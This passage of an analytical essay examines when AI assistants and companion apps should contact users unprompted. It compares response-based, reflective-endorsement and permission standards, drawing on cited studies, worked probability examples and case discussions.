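No published trial seems to have randomly varied whether the AI or the user starts the conversation. Two sets of participants did receive something close to unrequested contact. In Shi and colleagues' experiments the AI always opened with a greeting, and participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial got daily reminders to talk. Neither set was compared with people who got no greeting or reminders.

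*RealCompanion* (2026) describes the complete message logs of ten people who used a companion app. The companion sent the first message on 217 of 430 days, counting each participant's days separately. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but a study of "companion use" may largely be a study of how people answer the companion's messages.

Interviews suggest how these messages could produce attachment. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user recognised that her companion's occasional unprompted messages might be the platform nudging her to chat, but after talking with him for a while, she still came to feel that his sense of time depended almost entirely on their conversations. Other users said that their companions often expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the companion's well-being. Leo might then answer at nine because he doesn't want to leave someone waiting,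 even though nobody is. If he stopped answering to break the habit, he might get more messages, since Feng and colleagues found companion code that sends messages when the user is silent.

To test this directly, researchers could give two groups the same AI companion but let it start conversations only with the first group. After a month or two, they would turn off these unprompted messages. If the first group missed the messages but was no better off than the second, the messages would resemble Parfit's drug. If the first group was less lonely than the second, and stayed less lonely for a while after the messages stopped, the messages would have given people something besides a wish for more of them.

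### Friendships create wishes too

Friendship creates the wish to see a particular person and then satisfies it, and much the same is true of having children or learning to love opera. If a wish were suspect because contact had produced it, most of what people care about would be suspect. Leo was indifferent to his companion in the first week, but people are often indifferent at first to those who later become their friends.

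Parfit's test works well for friendship, because people who compare a life with friends to a life without them nearly always prefer the first, whichever they are living. An addict would reject addiction whether addicted or not. AI companions are contested because people's preferences may depend on whether they already have one, in which case the test gives no clear answer.

A companion that never writes first may also leave the people who could most use a conversation without one. Starting a conversation takes some confidence or energy, and a lonely or depressed person may have little of either. Someone housebound might understand that regular messages can become a habit and create the wish for more, and still prefer an evening with a message to one without. Some of the women whom Feng and colleagues interviewed deliberately chose this by scheduling their companions' wake-ups, and the relationships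 in the study had lasted between three months and two years. These women had chosen the arrangement as a whole, which is close to a global preference, though the study would not have included people who had given up on their companions.

The evidence of harm is also mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines transcripts of people talking to companions. Seeking comfort from the AI was common, but distress about the attachment appeared in only two transcripts (2.8%). *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey that linked attachment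 to both greater well-being and a less clear sense of self, though the survey can't establish whether the attachment came first.

So attachment need not be a harm, and a companion's maker can fairly say that most users will not regret it. The comparison with friendship is weaker when we ask who benefits from creating the wish. A friend who rings every night gives up their own evenings, whereas a companion's maker earns more if Leo comes to need the companion's messages. That doesn't make his attachment false, but it is a good reason not to let the maker cite it as proof that the messages were right.

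Practical assistants raise a milder version of the problem. A reminder about an unpaid invoice doesn't make anyone long for reminders, but a person who gets reliable reminders may stop keeping a list, and after a year they will need the assistant in a way they didn't before. Most people would accept that trade if offered it at the start, just as they accepted no longer memorising phone numbers. The trade still changes what they need, and that change will make the assistant's record of useful reminders look better each month.

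## Can an assistant find out what its user would endorse?

The two sides also disagree about measurement. Defenders of revealed preference argue that assistants send messages too often for anyone to find out which ones users endorse. A user who gets 20 messages a day and thinks about each for 30 seconds would spend ten minutes a day on reviews, probably longer than they spend reading the messages.

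An assistant's maker can judge a contact policy without reviewing every message. Just as pollsters interview only some voters, it can ask users about a sample of messages and draw conclusions about the rule that produced them. The results depend on when it asks and who answers. Each question is also an interruption, so asking too often adds to the problem the maker is trying to measure.

### Asking in advance

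An assistant can ask users beforehand what they want to hear about, while it can still choose not to contact them. But users then have to predict what they will want, and they may be wrong about what drives their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of invented emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. Participants mostly chose emails that would take effort to write, and urgency made no measurable difference. Yet when they ranked four possible reasons for wanting help, they put urgency first. A rule that weighted the reasons by these rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights derived from the choices.

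Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of surveys, but their evidence is fairly weak. Urgency and effort had nearly the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18), and all three rules did only slightly better than always guessing the more common answer (55.2%). The behaviour was also hypothetical, since nobody received any help, so the study compares what people say about their reasons in general with what they say about particular emails. A maker could therefore show users sample messages instead of asking them to state principles.

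Some people cannot say what they want. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) reports interviews with 12 daily users of Chinese content apps. Nine had wanted something different from their feed but couldn't say what. When a prototype offered them options to click, all 12 clicked instead of typing. Options make answering easier, but the designer chooses them, and very few users will ask for no contact if the menu lists only "hourly", "daily" and "when relevant".

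A conversation can explore a user's preferences in more depth than a menu of options can. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes using a language model to guide people through a dialogue about their values. The method assumes that people facing a new situation form their preferences by reflecting, rather than already having them. If so, the dialogue helps form the preferences it records, and the model leading it may influence them.

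Prompts to reflect also tend to draw attention to whatever is on the screen. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that puts such prompts in a social media feed. People who received the prompts stated preferences more often than people who didn't, but mostly about particular topics and seldom about pacing or compulsive use. An assistant that puts a question under a price alert may likewise learn that its user has no interest in televisions, but not that the user would really like to have the evening free.

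### Rating each message

A rating button records the user's first reaction with one tap. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Need Help?*, 2024) tested something similar in a programming assistant that offered suggestions without being asked. Each of 65 students spent 20 minutes coding with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three versions of the assistant. Two versions waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions. The third waited only five seconds and showed more suggestions at a time.

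All three versions raised the students' output, by about 12% to 18%. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the students who had used one slower version and 80% of those who had used the other preferred it to the chatbot, compared with only 47% for the frequent version. Students opened more suggestions with the frequent version than with the slower version it was built from (9.5 per task against 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1). Neither difference was statistically significant, but an assistant that learned from opens would have moved towards the version that students liked least.

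The clicks in this experiment are responses. The survey is closer to a reflective judgement because students assessed a whole way of working, though they did so within minutes of finishing.

The students could also accept or delete each suggestion, and some found these buttons distracting. They used them only 75 times in total, and 69 of those (92%) were acceptances. This acceptance rate doesn't show how many students disliked the frequent version. Accepting a suggestion also let a student ask questions about it, so acceptance didn't always mean approval.

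What the assistant learns also depends on how it words the question. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes a test of an AI helper for a computer game in which four of ten players objected to its unsolicited advice. They rarely objected to the content of the advice, and several of them liked the helper's explanations when they had asked for them. Given a button labelled "Was this useful?", players could have marked many of these interruptions as successes, so "Should I have sent this?" would be a better question.

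### Reviewing fifty messages out of a thousand

A review at the end of the week lets people judge the messages together, after they have had time to see how things turned out. But the result depends on the timing of the review, because people's preferences can change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by whether a person still supports the course events took, given the preferences they have at the end of a period. By this definition, a person can endorse messages after a week and no longer endorse them after a year.

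Suppose an assistant sends one message to each of 1,000 users and asks them a week later whether it was worth having. Fifty answer, and 20 of them say yes. The estimate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14.

The true share is therefore probably between 26% and 54%. The send threshold in the evening messages example was 25%, so the assistant should carry on, although the low end of the range is only one percentage point above that.

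This treats the 50 as a random sample, but people who answer surveys often differ from those who don't. Suppose satisfied users are twice as likely to answer. If e is the true share of satisfied users, then the share s among the answers is

s = 2e / (1 + e), so that e = s / (2 − s).

When s is 0.40, e is 0.25. To check this, imagine that 250 of the 1,000 users are satisfied and 8% of them reply, while 4% of the other 750 do. That gives 20 satisfied answers and 30 dissatisfied ones, exactly what the maker received. The same 50 answers fit very different situations:

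| Who is more likely to answer | Estimated share of messages worth having | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 40% | 26% to 54% |
| Satisfied users, by two to one | 25% | 15% to 37% |
| Dissatisfied users, by two to one | 57% | 42% to 70% |

In the middle row, the messages do as much harm as good on average. Collecting ten times as many answers would cut the margin of error to about 4 points, but the estimate would still be 15 points too high.

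The effort would be better spent choosing 40 of the 950 people who didn't answer and trying much harder to reach them. If ten of the 40 say the message was worth having, the corrected estimate is (20 + 0.25 × 950) / 1,000, or about 26%. But this means pestering people who have already ignored one request. The maker could instead ask users when they next open the app, which interrupts nobody but misses everyone who has stopped opening it.

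Fifty answers is also a small sample. Split evenly across five kinds of message, it gives ten answers per kind, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. That is enough to detect that users hate one kind of message, but not to choose between two that they mildly like.

Repeated reviews become a burden themselves. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that contacted 12 graduate students every morning and evening for two weeks to discuss their plans. The students often corrected or negotiated with it, and sometimes resisted or disengaged. If the people who find contact most tiresome are also the first to stop answering, the results of a weekly review will improve as they drop out. The coach's evening questions referred to what the student had planned that morning. Similarly specific questions would suit a weekly review, because people can judge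 a particular message more easily than "your notifications this week".

### Group deliberation

People may also judge better after hearing what others think. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recruited 89 people to chat in groups of two to four about research, or about a trip or event they might plan. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have added. For each message, group members marked the best point in the conversation and the range of points they would have accepted, or said it should not appear at all. They then saw one another's answers and could change their own.

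Participants kept the same best point in 85% of the judgements they revisited. This suggests they meant their first answers, though people also tend to stick to what they first said. A participant's choice matched another group member's best point only 41% of the time, but fell within that member's acceptable range 76% of the time. So it makes more sense for an assistant to aim for an acceptable time than for the best one.

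The method is slow and expensive. Each participant received a $35 gift card for a 90-minute session, which is about $3 per judgement across all 1,091. The method suits a shared chat, where one message interrupts everyone. A panel of users could also use it to recommend an assistant's default settings, but the assistant couldn't infer Ruth's view of her evening messages from the panel's.

### Comparing users with people who get no messages

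A company can withhold messages from a random group of users and later compare their satisfaction with that of users who received the messages, much as Facebook did in its year-long test. This works even when people don't notice how the messages affect them, as happened in the study of batched notifications.

The comparison needs many people. Suppose satisfaction on a seven-point scale has a standard deviation of 1.2, and the messages change it by 0.1. For an 80% chance of detecting this, a common rule of thumb requires

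16 × 1.2² / 0.1² ≈ 2,300 people in each group.

A large company can easily run an experiment that withholds messages from some users, but it learns only the average effect. If messages make 60% of users one point happier and 40% one point less happy, the average is a gain of 0.2, and the company may keep sending them to everybody. It also has to choose which outcome to compare, and if it chooses active days, it is measuring engagement again. The company also shouldn't withhold fraud warnings from anyone for an experiment.

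### Predicting the user's view

Asking users takes up their time, so an assistant's maker may prefer to have a language model predict what each user would say. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such models, called digital twins, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. In 19 new studies, they compared the twin's answers with the person's own on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article.

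Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 0.83. Even random answers score fairly well on this measure, so the correlation is more informative, because it shows whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
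|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Only demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Suppose a maker used such a twin to divide users into the half that wants evening messages more and the half that wants them less. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 would put about 56% of people in the correct half, compared with 50% by chance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem in predictions of personality. Many models made predictions close to the population average, so their average error was low even though they had learned little about the individual.

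Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they represented. A maker could easily mistake an unusually rational twin for the user's reflective self, but the maker would only be assuming the "inner rational agent" that Infante and colleagues criticised.

An assistant could do better than these twins. It has its user's calendar and correspondence instead of a questionnaire, and it can learn from the user's earlier reviews of its messages, which are much closer to what it has to predict. Newer models may also help. Its maker can test this by having it predict what Ruth will say in Sunday's review and then asking her.

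### What researchers train assistants on

Research on when an assistant should speak has mostly used simulated people, because studies with real people are slow and raise privacy concerns. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 32 simulated residents of a virtual house. Every two and a half minutes, an assistant either made a suggestion or stayed silent. A language model playing the resident then gave that choice up to four points, one each for content, frequency, timing and manner. Over 14 simulated days, the average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3, and the assistant went from making 24 suggestions an hour, one at every opportunity, to about six.

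Six suggestions an hour is still one every ten minutes, which few people would put up with at home. Part of the difficulty is scoring silence. For how well the content suited the resident, suggestions averaged 0.83 by the end and silence only 0.61, perhaps because silence has no content to assess. The signal in this research is a simulated quick rating, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge covers immediate rewards. They leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

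In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on about 100,000 simulated reactions and then let it adapt to individuals. It learned from whether they accepted, rejected or ignored a suggestion, from quick ratings of one to five, and from optional comments. The assistant treated an ignored suggestion as a sign that something was wrong, although someone may ignore a message only because it needs no answer.

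Thirty-four real participants preferred the personalised assistant's replies to those of a version without personalisation in 62% of comparisons. But they were judging short illustrated scenes, and the assistant had adapted to simulated people rather than to them. A maker that relied on simulated approval could also get very different results by changing the model that simulated the user. The assistant's timing suited the simulated user at 88% of possible moments when the model was GPT-4.1, but at only 40% when it was Llama-3.1-70B.

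Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants*, worked on learning from feedback as it arrives. Their system counts how often contact was right at a given time of day and stage of an activity (n₁), and how often silence was right (n₀). It estimates the chance that contact is right now as

p = (n₁ + κp₀) / (n₁ + n₀ + κ)

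where p₀ is the user's overall rate and κ, which they set to 2.5, controls how much weight that rate gets. Suppose a user has wanted contact at 1% of all moments, but also on the one occasion the system has seen them making breakfast. The estimate for breakfast is 1.025 / 3.5, or about 0.29, so a single welcome message doesn't convince the system that breakfast is always a good time. The system makes a second estimate from similar activities and combines the two.

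The system did much better than earlier methods on simulated users. It found 41% of the right moments, and about a quarter of the moments it chose were right. But a language model had decided which moments were right, labelling 1,814 of the 160,632 possible moments that way. The signal is therefore a simulated quick judgement, though in practice the system would learn from real users.

The system also received feedback after every decision, including decisions to stay silent, whereas real users hardly ever give feedback when an assistant doesn't write. When the researchers removed three quarters of the feedback at random, the system's main score fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. If satisfied users had instead been more likely to respond, as in the survey example, the system would also have learned to write too often.

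The conversations that Wang, Yu and colleagues collected are the closest this research comes to a reflective judgement. The researchers gave 15 language models the participants' messages and asked them to decide when to add each one to the conversation. For 58% of messages, models that could see the whole conversation chose a point that at least one participant had called the best. When the models had to decide turn by turn, as a real assistant would, this fell to 19%, and 46% of their attempts came too early for every participant. People who had not taken part in the conversations reached 24% under the same conditions.

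The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 93% of their justifications for speaking, the models argued only that the message was relevant to the current turn, and they almost never considered waiting. OpenAI also cites relevance as the reason for messages from its dots, but these results suggest that relevance is a poor guide to timing.

These judgements are good evidence about when to send a useful message, but not about how many to send. Participants rejected a message outright in only 44 of 1,091 judgements, as might be expected, since they had written the messages to be helpful. They also considered one message at a time and already knew how the conversation had gone.

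### When a prediction contradicts the user

The main danger in predicting what people would endorse is that a system may use the prediction to justify ignoring what they say. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that someone who claims to know what another person's "real" self wants can feel entitled to disregard that person's actual wishes. A developer that profits when its assistant contacts users could tell itself that those who muted the assistant would welcome its messages if they thought it through.

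Well-meant predictions can go wrong too. When most people would endorse what they ask for, even a fairly accurate model can be wrong in most of the cases where it predicts they wouldn't. Suppose 100 users ask for nightly messages, and 80 of them would still want the messages after reviewing a month of them. A model predicts each person's later view correctly 70% of the time, far better than the 56% above. It would wrongly predict regret for 24 of the 80 and correctly predict it for 14 of the other 20. If the assistant stopped writing to all 38, it would be wrong about 24 of them, or 63%.

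The assistant can still use the prediction as a reason to ask. It could show those 38 users last month's messages and let them decide whether to continue, which would require each of them to answer only one question.

*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a study of smart glasses, proposes that users should be able to see which cue changed the way a system intervenes and to switch off that kind of inference. If an assistant writes to someone more often because it has inferred from their late-night typing that they are lonely, they should be able to find that out and turn the inference off. The paper also treats dismissing a message, overriding a decision, undoing an action and disabling unrequested help as separate controls. If users can only dismiss a message, the assistant has to guess which of these they meant.

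But people can read only so many reasons, and *Interpretive Proactivity* (2026) warns that explaining every interpretation would clutter the screen. When a system marks only its doubtful guesses, people catch more of the errors it has marked and fewer of those it hasn't, so the net gain can be close to zero. The assistant would probably do better to keep the reasons one tap away and show them unprompted only when it changes how often it writes.

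Staying silent when unsure is the simplest safeguard, and one trial gives it some support. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a tutor that watched 40 learners work and wrote only when it had evidence of a mistake. It stayed silent after 96% of its analyses and never wrote to eight of the learners. The others received about four messages each and rated them as supportive, not as interruptions. Fraud warnings are an exception, because even a small chance of fraud is enough to justify sending one.

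It is also hard to tell when an assistant should have sent a message but didn't. Of the 12 learners who wished the tutor had written more, 11 had already received a message from it. The learners who heard nothing may have needed no help, or they may not have known what they were missing. An assistant can partly solve this by keeping a list of the messages it decided not to send. The user can review the list later and mark any they would have wanted, so the maker learns what users think of the assistant's decisions to stay silent without interrupting them.

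## Cases where the standards give different answers

Some disagreements between the standards about whether to send a message would disappear if the assistant knew more. Others would remain even if it had perfect foresight and knew whether its user would open the message, what the user would think of it a month later, and what would have happened without it.

### A streak reminder that the user opens and regrets

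Priya's language app shows that she has practised for 200 days in a row. At 10:40 p.m. her assistant messages her that the streak will end in 80 minutes. She opens the message, does the shortest lesson she can find and goes to bed annoyed. This happens on 27 nights in a month, and afterwards she says five of those reminders were worth having.

The reminders work by the revealed-preference standard because the user responds to them, and by Duolingo's stricter measure because she finishes a lesson. But most of them should stop if the standard is what she endorses on reflection. Under the permission view, the answer depends on what she agreed to. If she tapped "allow reminders" on her first day, the reminders are permitted until she withdraws that permission.

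If she regrets the timing, a reminder at six would satisfy all three standards. If she regrets the lesson itself, because two minutes of easy questions teach her nothing, she might prefer three longer sessions a week and no streak.

The streak complicates her ratings. Suppose losing it would leave her worse off by 5, and doing a late lesson to keep it leaves her worse off by 1. Tonight's reminder is then worth 4 to her, and she could sincerely say she was glad of it. But losing the streak hurts her only because the app resets a number. Without a streak, she could skip the lesson and lose nothing, so she can approve of every reminder and still be worse off than if there were no streak. An assistant could ask her whether she wants to keep the streak at all, which the app's maker has less reason to do.

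Even if the assistant could predict with certainty each night that Priya would open the reminder and regret it, it would still need to know whether her opening it or her regret should count.

### A prompt that the user asked for and now ignores

In January, Sam asked his assistant to suggest a walk after lunch and to remind him at eight to take his blood pressure tablet. By March, he was ignoring both messages. A rule based on his response would stop them. On the permission view, the assistant should keep sending them because he asked for them and hasn't withdrawn the request. If someone asked him, he would probably say he still wants them.

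A user can follow the advice in a notification without responding to the notification itself. Sam may see the reminder on his locked screen and take his tablet without touching the phone. To judge the prompts, the assistant has to know what he does after each one. A series of trials called HeartSteps measured how much people walked after receiving prompts.

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counts four trials of it since 2015. All four were micro-randomised, meaning software decided at random, many times per person, whether to send a prompt. Researchers can then compare moments with and without a prompt to see what the prompt changed.

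Yu and Qian (2024) reanalysed the first trial in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*. The trial's 37 participants each had five decision times a day for 42 days, at hours they had chosen. If a participant was driving or already walking, the software sent nothing. Otherwise, it randomly sent a suggestion to walk (probability 0.3), a suggestion to get up and move briefly (0.3), or nothing (0.4). A wristband counted participants' steps. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), participants could also switch the suggestions off for one, two, four or eight hours.

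Averaged over the six weeks and both kinds of suggestion, a prompt added about 35 steps in the next half hour to an average of 253, a difference that could be due to chance. The suggestions to walk did better. By Yu and Qian's estimates they raised steps in that half hour by about 22% on average, but the effect was much larger at first. After k decision times, a suggestion to walk multiplied a person's steps by roughly

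e^(0.730 − 0.005k), where e is about 2.72.

That is about double at the start, 62% more after ten days, 26% more after 20 days, and no gain after about 29 days. This formula assumes a steady decline. When Yu and Qian allowed the decline to take other shapes, the benefits were clearest in roughly the first ten days. At the end of the first week, suggestions worked only on weekdays, and they worked better on people who had been sitting still.

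The same response-based rule would have led to three different conclusions from these data, depending on when and how the effect was estimated. After one week, suggestions to walk would have counted as a great success. Under the average over all six weeks, the rule would have kept them and dropped the other kind, whose average effect was close to zero. With an estimate updated every day, it would have stopped the suggestions to walk around the start of the fifth week.

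Stopping might also have been a mistake, because a prompt can have effects that last longer than half an hour. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) looks at whether suggestions in the first five weeks changed how much people walked in the sixth. The average estimate was 69 extra steps a day, with a range from 107 fewer to 245 more, so there may have been no effect. But the estimate for a suggestion at the start was 344 extra steps a day, perhaps because early prompts help people form a habit. With so few participants, an early effect is only a possibility, but a rule based on the next half hour alone could not have detected it.

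The second and third trials tried to allow for this. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains that their algorithm was rewarded for the steps people took in the next 30 minutes plus an estimate, based on the first trial, of later benefit. The algorithm also always kept the chance of sending a prompt above zero and below 100%. The researchers did this to get data for the next trial, but it also lets an algorithm detect whether prompts have started working again. The second trial followed 59 heart patients for six months, the third followed 60 for nine months, and a fourth followed 79 overweight adults for a year.

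*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) suggests that the effect of prompts might fade because people get used to them or find them a burden. Step counts can't show which of these has happened. Someone who no longer notices the prompts may want new wording or a two-week break, while someone who finds them a burden may want them to stop.

Which response a rule counts can matter even more than when that response occurs. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, sent 287 people with high blood pressure about one notification a day for up to six months, randomising whether to send one at 187,517 moments. Activity notifications didn't measurably change steps in the next hour. Diet notifications didn't change how many lower-salt choices people reported over the next day, but they nearly doubled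 use of the study's app within an hour. A rule that counted app use would have sent more diet notifications, while one that counted food choices would have stopped sending them. The app-use result came from an exploratory analysis. Opening the app was also at least a step towards the goal, since the messages encouraged people to look up foods there.

Sam's two prompts also differ in what is at stake. Suppose each changes what he does one time in 20, a probability of 0.05. If a walk is worth three times the annoyance of a prompt, the send threshold is 0.25, so the assistant should stop suggesting walks. If taking a tablet is worth 40 times the annoyance, the threshold is 1/41, or about 0.024, so the assistant should keep sending the reminder.

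The standards disagree here mostly because the assistant can't reliably predict when a prompt will work. With perfect foresight, it would message Sam only on days when the prompt would get him to walk or take his tablet, and he would have requested, acted on and approved of nearly all those messages. Until its predictions improve, the assistant can ask him once whether to keep, change or stop each prompt.

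### "Thinking of you"

Maria lives alone and has few visitors. Most evenings her AI companion writes that it has been thinking of her, and she has answered every time, usually within minutes.

A system that judges its messages by whether Maria replies will keep writing to her, and may well write more. But she answers everything, so her replies don't show which messages she loved and which she answered out of courtesy. A careful defender of revealed preference would look at other behaviour, such as how often she starts a conversation herself or what she puts aside to reply.

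On the permission view, the companion may write to Maria first only if she has agreed to it. Installing the app doesn't count as agreement if she wasn't told that the companion would write first.

Maria's considered opinion is harder to establish. It has to be informed, and "thinking of you" is misleading if a timer ran the model and nothing had happened since the last conversation. She might not mind, since even people who set such timers themselves can feel that the companion chose to write. She might mind a lot if she has been leaving her sister's house early to avoid keeping the companion waiting. Her answer would probably depend most on whether the messages add to her time with other people or replace it.

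Like Leo, Maria might be equally glad a year from now whether or not the messages continued. Even an assistant with perfect foresight would therefore need a standard for deciding whether to keep sending them. The maker could reasonably ask her, during a daytime conversation, how often she wants the companion to write, with "only when I write first" among the options. It could also replace "thinking of you" with something honest, such as a question about the garden she mentioned.

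### An unrequested discovery

OpenAI's examples for dots are mostly about money, such as the tester's forgotten invoice, the higher internet bill and the television that is now $300 cheaper. In the television example, the dot also checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the product, so they don't show what a typical message is like.

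Response and endorsement both support sending such a message, since nearly everyone would open it, act on it and stay glad they got it. The permission view supports it less clearly, because the user never asked anyone to go through old purchases. OpenAI's help page says that users choose what a dot can do on its own, but permission to read, permission to write and permission to act are separate. Someone who connects an inbox so that a dot can find a flight confirmation hasn't asked to hear about everything else in it.

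Small facts could reverse the answer. The tester might have agreed to write the article for free as a favour to the editor. The bill might have risen because the user ordered a faster connection. A possible $300 refund can justify many mistaken messages, since even a 10% chance of getting it is worth $30 for a minute's reading, but a $2 increase can't. Deadlines also matter, because a refund that expires on Friday is no use in a list the user opens on Sunday. A message about a pharmacy bill could be correct and useful but still unwelcome if other people can see the screen.

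An assistant with perfect foresight would cause no false alarms or unwelcome discoveries. People who think it needs permission to contact the user would still want it to get that permission first, but permission to report anything that would cost the user more than $50 would cover the television and, very probably, the invoice.

### A user in danger who asked for no messages

In March, Nadia told her assistant never to message her first. In May, she told it that a former partner had found her new address and threatened her. She then closed the app and didn't return that evening.

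The user's behaviour gives the assistant no reason to write, since she switched messages off and hasn't come back. Her explicit instruction forbids it. Reflective endorsement may favour a message, because in March she was probably thinking of reminders and news, and few people who refuse those would also refuse help with a threat to their life. But the assistant would be guessing what a frightened person would think if she had time to reflect.

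A fourth consideration, which doesn't depend on this guess, is that Nadia's welfare may be a reason to message her regardless of what she prefers. People's wishes deserve respect partly because people usually know what is good for them, and partly because running one's own life is valuable in itself. Both reasons are weaker when following a setting could lead to her death, which would also take away all her later choices. A message is also a small intrusion. If it has a one in 200 chance of getting her to safety, it is worth sending as long as her safety matters more than 199 times as much as avoiding an unwanted message.

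Critics would call this paternalism because it overrides an adult's decision about her own life. She knows her former partner, her building and the local police, while the assistant has read only one paragraph. The harm of a message may not be small either. If her former partner has her phone, a notification could reveal that she has asked for help. It is also hard to limit how much contact welfare would justify. Loneliness and lack of exercise damage people's health, so a company that profits from contact could find a welfare reason to write to almost anyone.

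In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize the man, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk of harm, and the man is able to judge it, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide. A message can only warn, so Mill's argument seems to allow it. Nadia, though, already knows about the danger and has refused messages, so this one would be worth sending only if it gave her something she lacks, such as a helpline number.

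The assistant's best opportunity is before she closes the app, when it can give her the number and ask whether it may check on her tomorrow and whether her phone is safe to write to. Asking to send one message about a danger she raised is very different from asking a lonely user late at night for wider permission. If she says no, she has confirmed that her refusal covers this situation, and the assistant should respect it unless there is strong evidence that she can't judge at all, for instance because she is delirious. If she leaves before it can ask, sending one message that reveals nothing on a locked screen is defensible, provided nothing suggests that someone else has her phone. If she doesn't answer, the assistant shouldn't send another.

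Concern for users' welfare can also be a reason to respect their refusals of contact. Suppose 1,000 people a year tell an assistant about a danger, and what it tells them during the conversation helps 100 of them. Writing to them afterwards against their wishes would help another 20, bringing the total to 12%. But if a fifth of them stop confiding in the assistant because they have heard that it ignores refusals, it will help only 12% of the remaining 800, or 96 people, which is fewer than the 100 it would help by respecting refusals.

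With perfect foresight, the assistant would know whether a message would help Nadia and who would see it. But her welfare and her authority over her own life would still conflict if the message would save her and she would refuse it even after careful thought.

### A considered view that changes from month to month

Omar reviews his messages carefully on the first of every month. In January he decides he wants one every night, in February none, and in March one every night again. Whenever messages arrive, he opens about the same share of them.

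If the standard is how Omar responds, the assistant should write to him every night all year. Under the permission view, it should follow his latest instruction, which is easy if he gives one each month. The answer under reflective endorsement is less clear, because Omar has thought carefully each time and reached different conclusions.

When a user changes his mind about how often he wants messages, the right frequency depends on why. If he is a teacher who wants quiet when he has exams to mark, his preference is stable but conditional, and the assistant can learn the condition. If he tires of messages after a month of them and misses them after a month without, fewer messages all year may suit him better. If he is nearly indifferent, the choice makes little difference to him.

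Sometimes the assistant will know only what he thought last month. Suppose a month of nightly messages is worth 10 to Omar if he wants them and −10 if he doesn't, a weekly summary is worth 4 or −1, and silence is worth zero. He wants messages in half of all months, and his view stays the same from one month to the next with probability r. If the assistant follows last month's view, the average month is worth

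½ × (10r − 10(1 − r)) = 10r − 5.

A weekly summary is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5, so following last month's view is better only if r is above 0.65.

Asking Omar every month would mostly solve this, but he may be sure in February that he wants silence and then regret it in March. It seems fair to let his February view decide about February, since that is when he lives with the result. This reasoning is less convincing for decisions with lasting effects, such as deleting everything the assistant has learned about him. For those, the assistant should prefer an option he can reverse, such as archiving its notes.

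| Case | By response | By reflective endorsement | By explicit permission | What could change the answer | With perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streak reminder | Send | Mostly stop | Send, if she allowed reminders | Whether she regrets the hour, the lesson or the streak | Conflict remains |
| Ignored prompt | Stop | Probably keep or change it | Continue until he withdraws the request | The stakes, and whether he acts without tapping | Conflict mostly disappears |
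| "Thinking of you" | Send, perhaps more often | Unclear | Send only if she agreed to it | Whether the messages replace time with people | Conflict remains |
| Unrequested discovery | Send | Send | Hold back, unless a broad permission covers it | The sum, the deadline and how private the subject is | Conflict mostly disappears |
| Danger after a refusal (welfare may favour one message) | Stay silent | Possibly send | Stay silent | Whether she meant to refuse help in danger, and who can see her phone | Conflict remains |
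| Changing considered view | Send every night | Follow this month's view | Follow the latest instruction | Why his view changes | Conflict partly remains |
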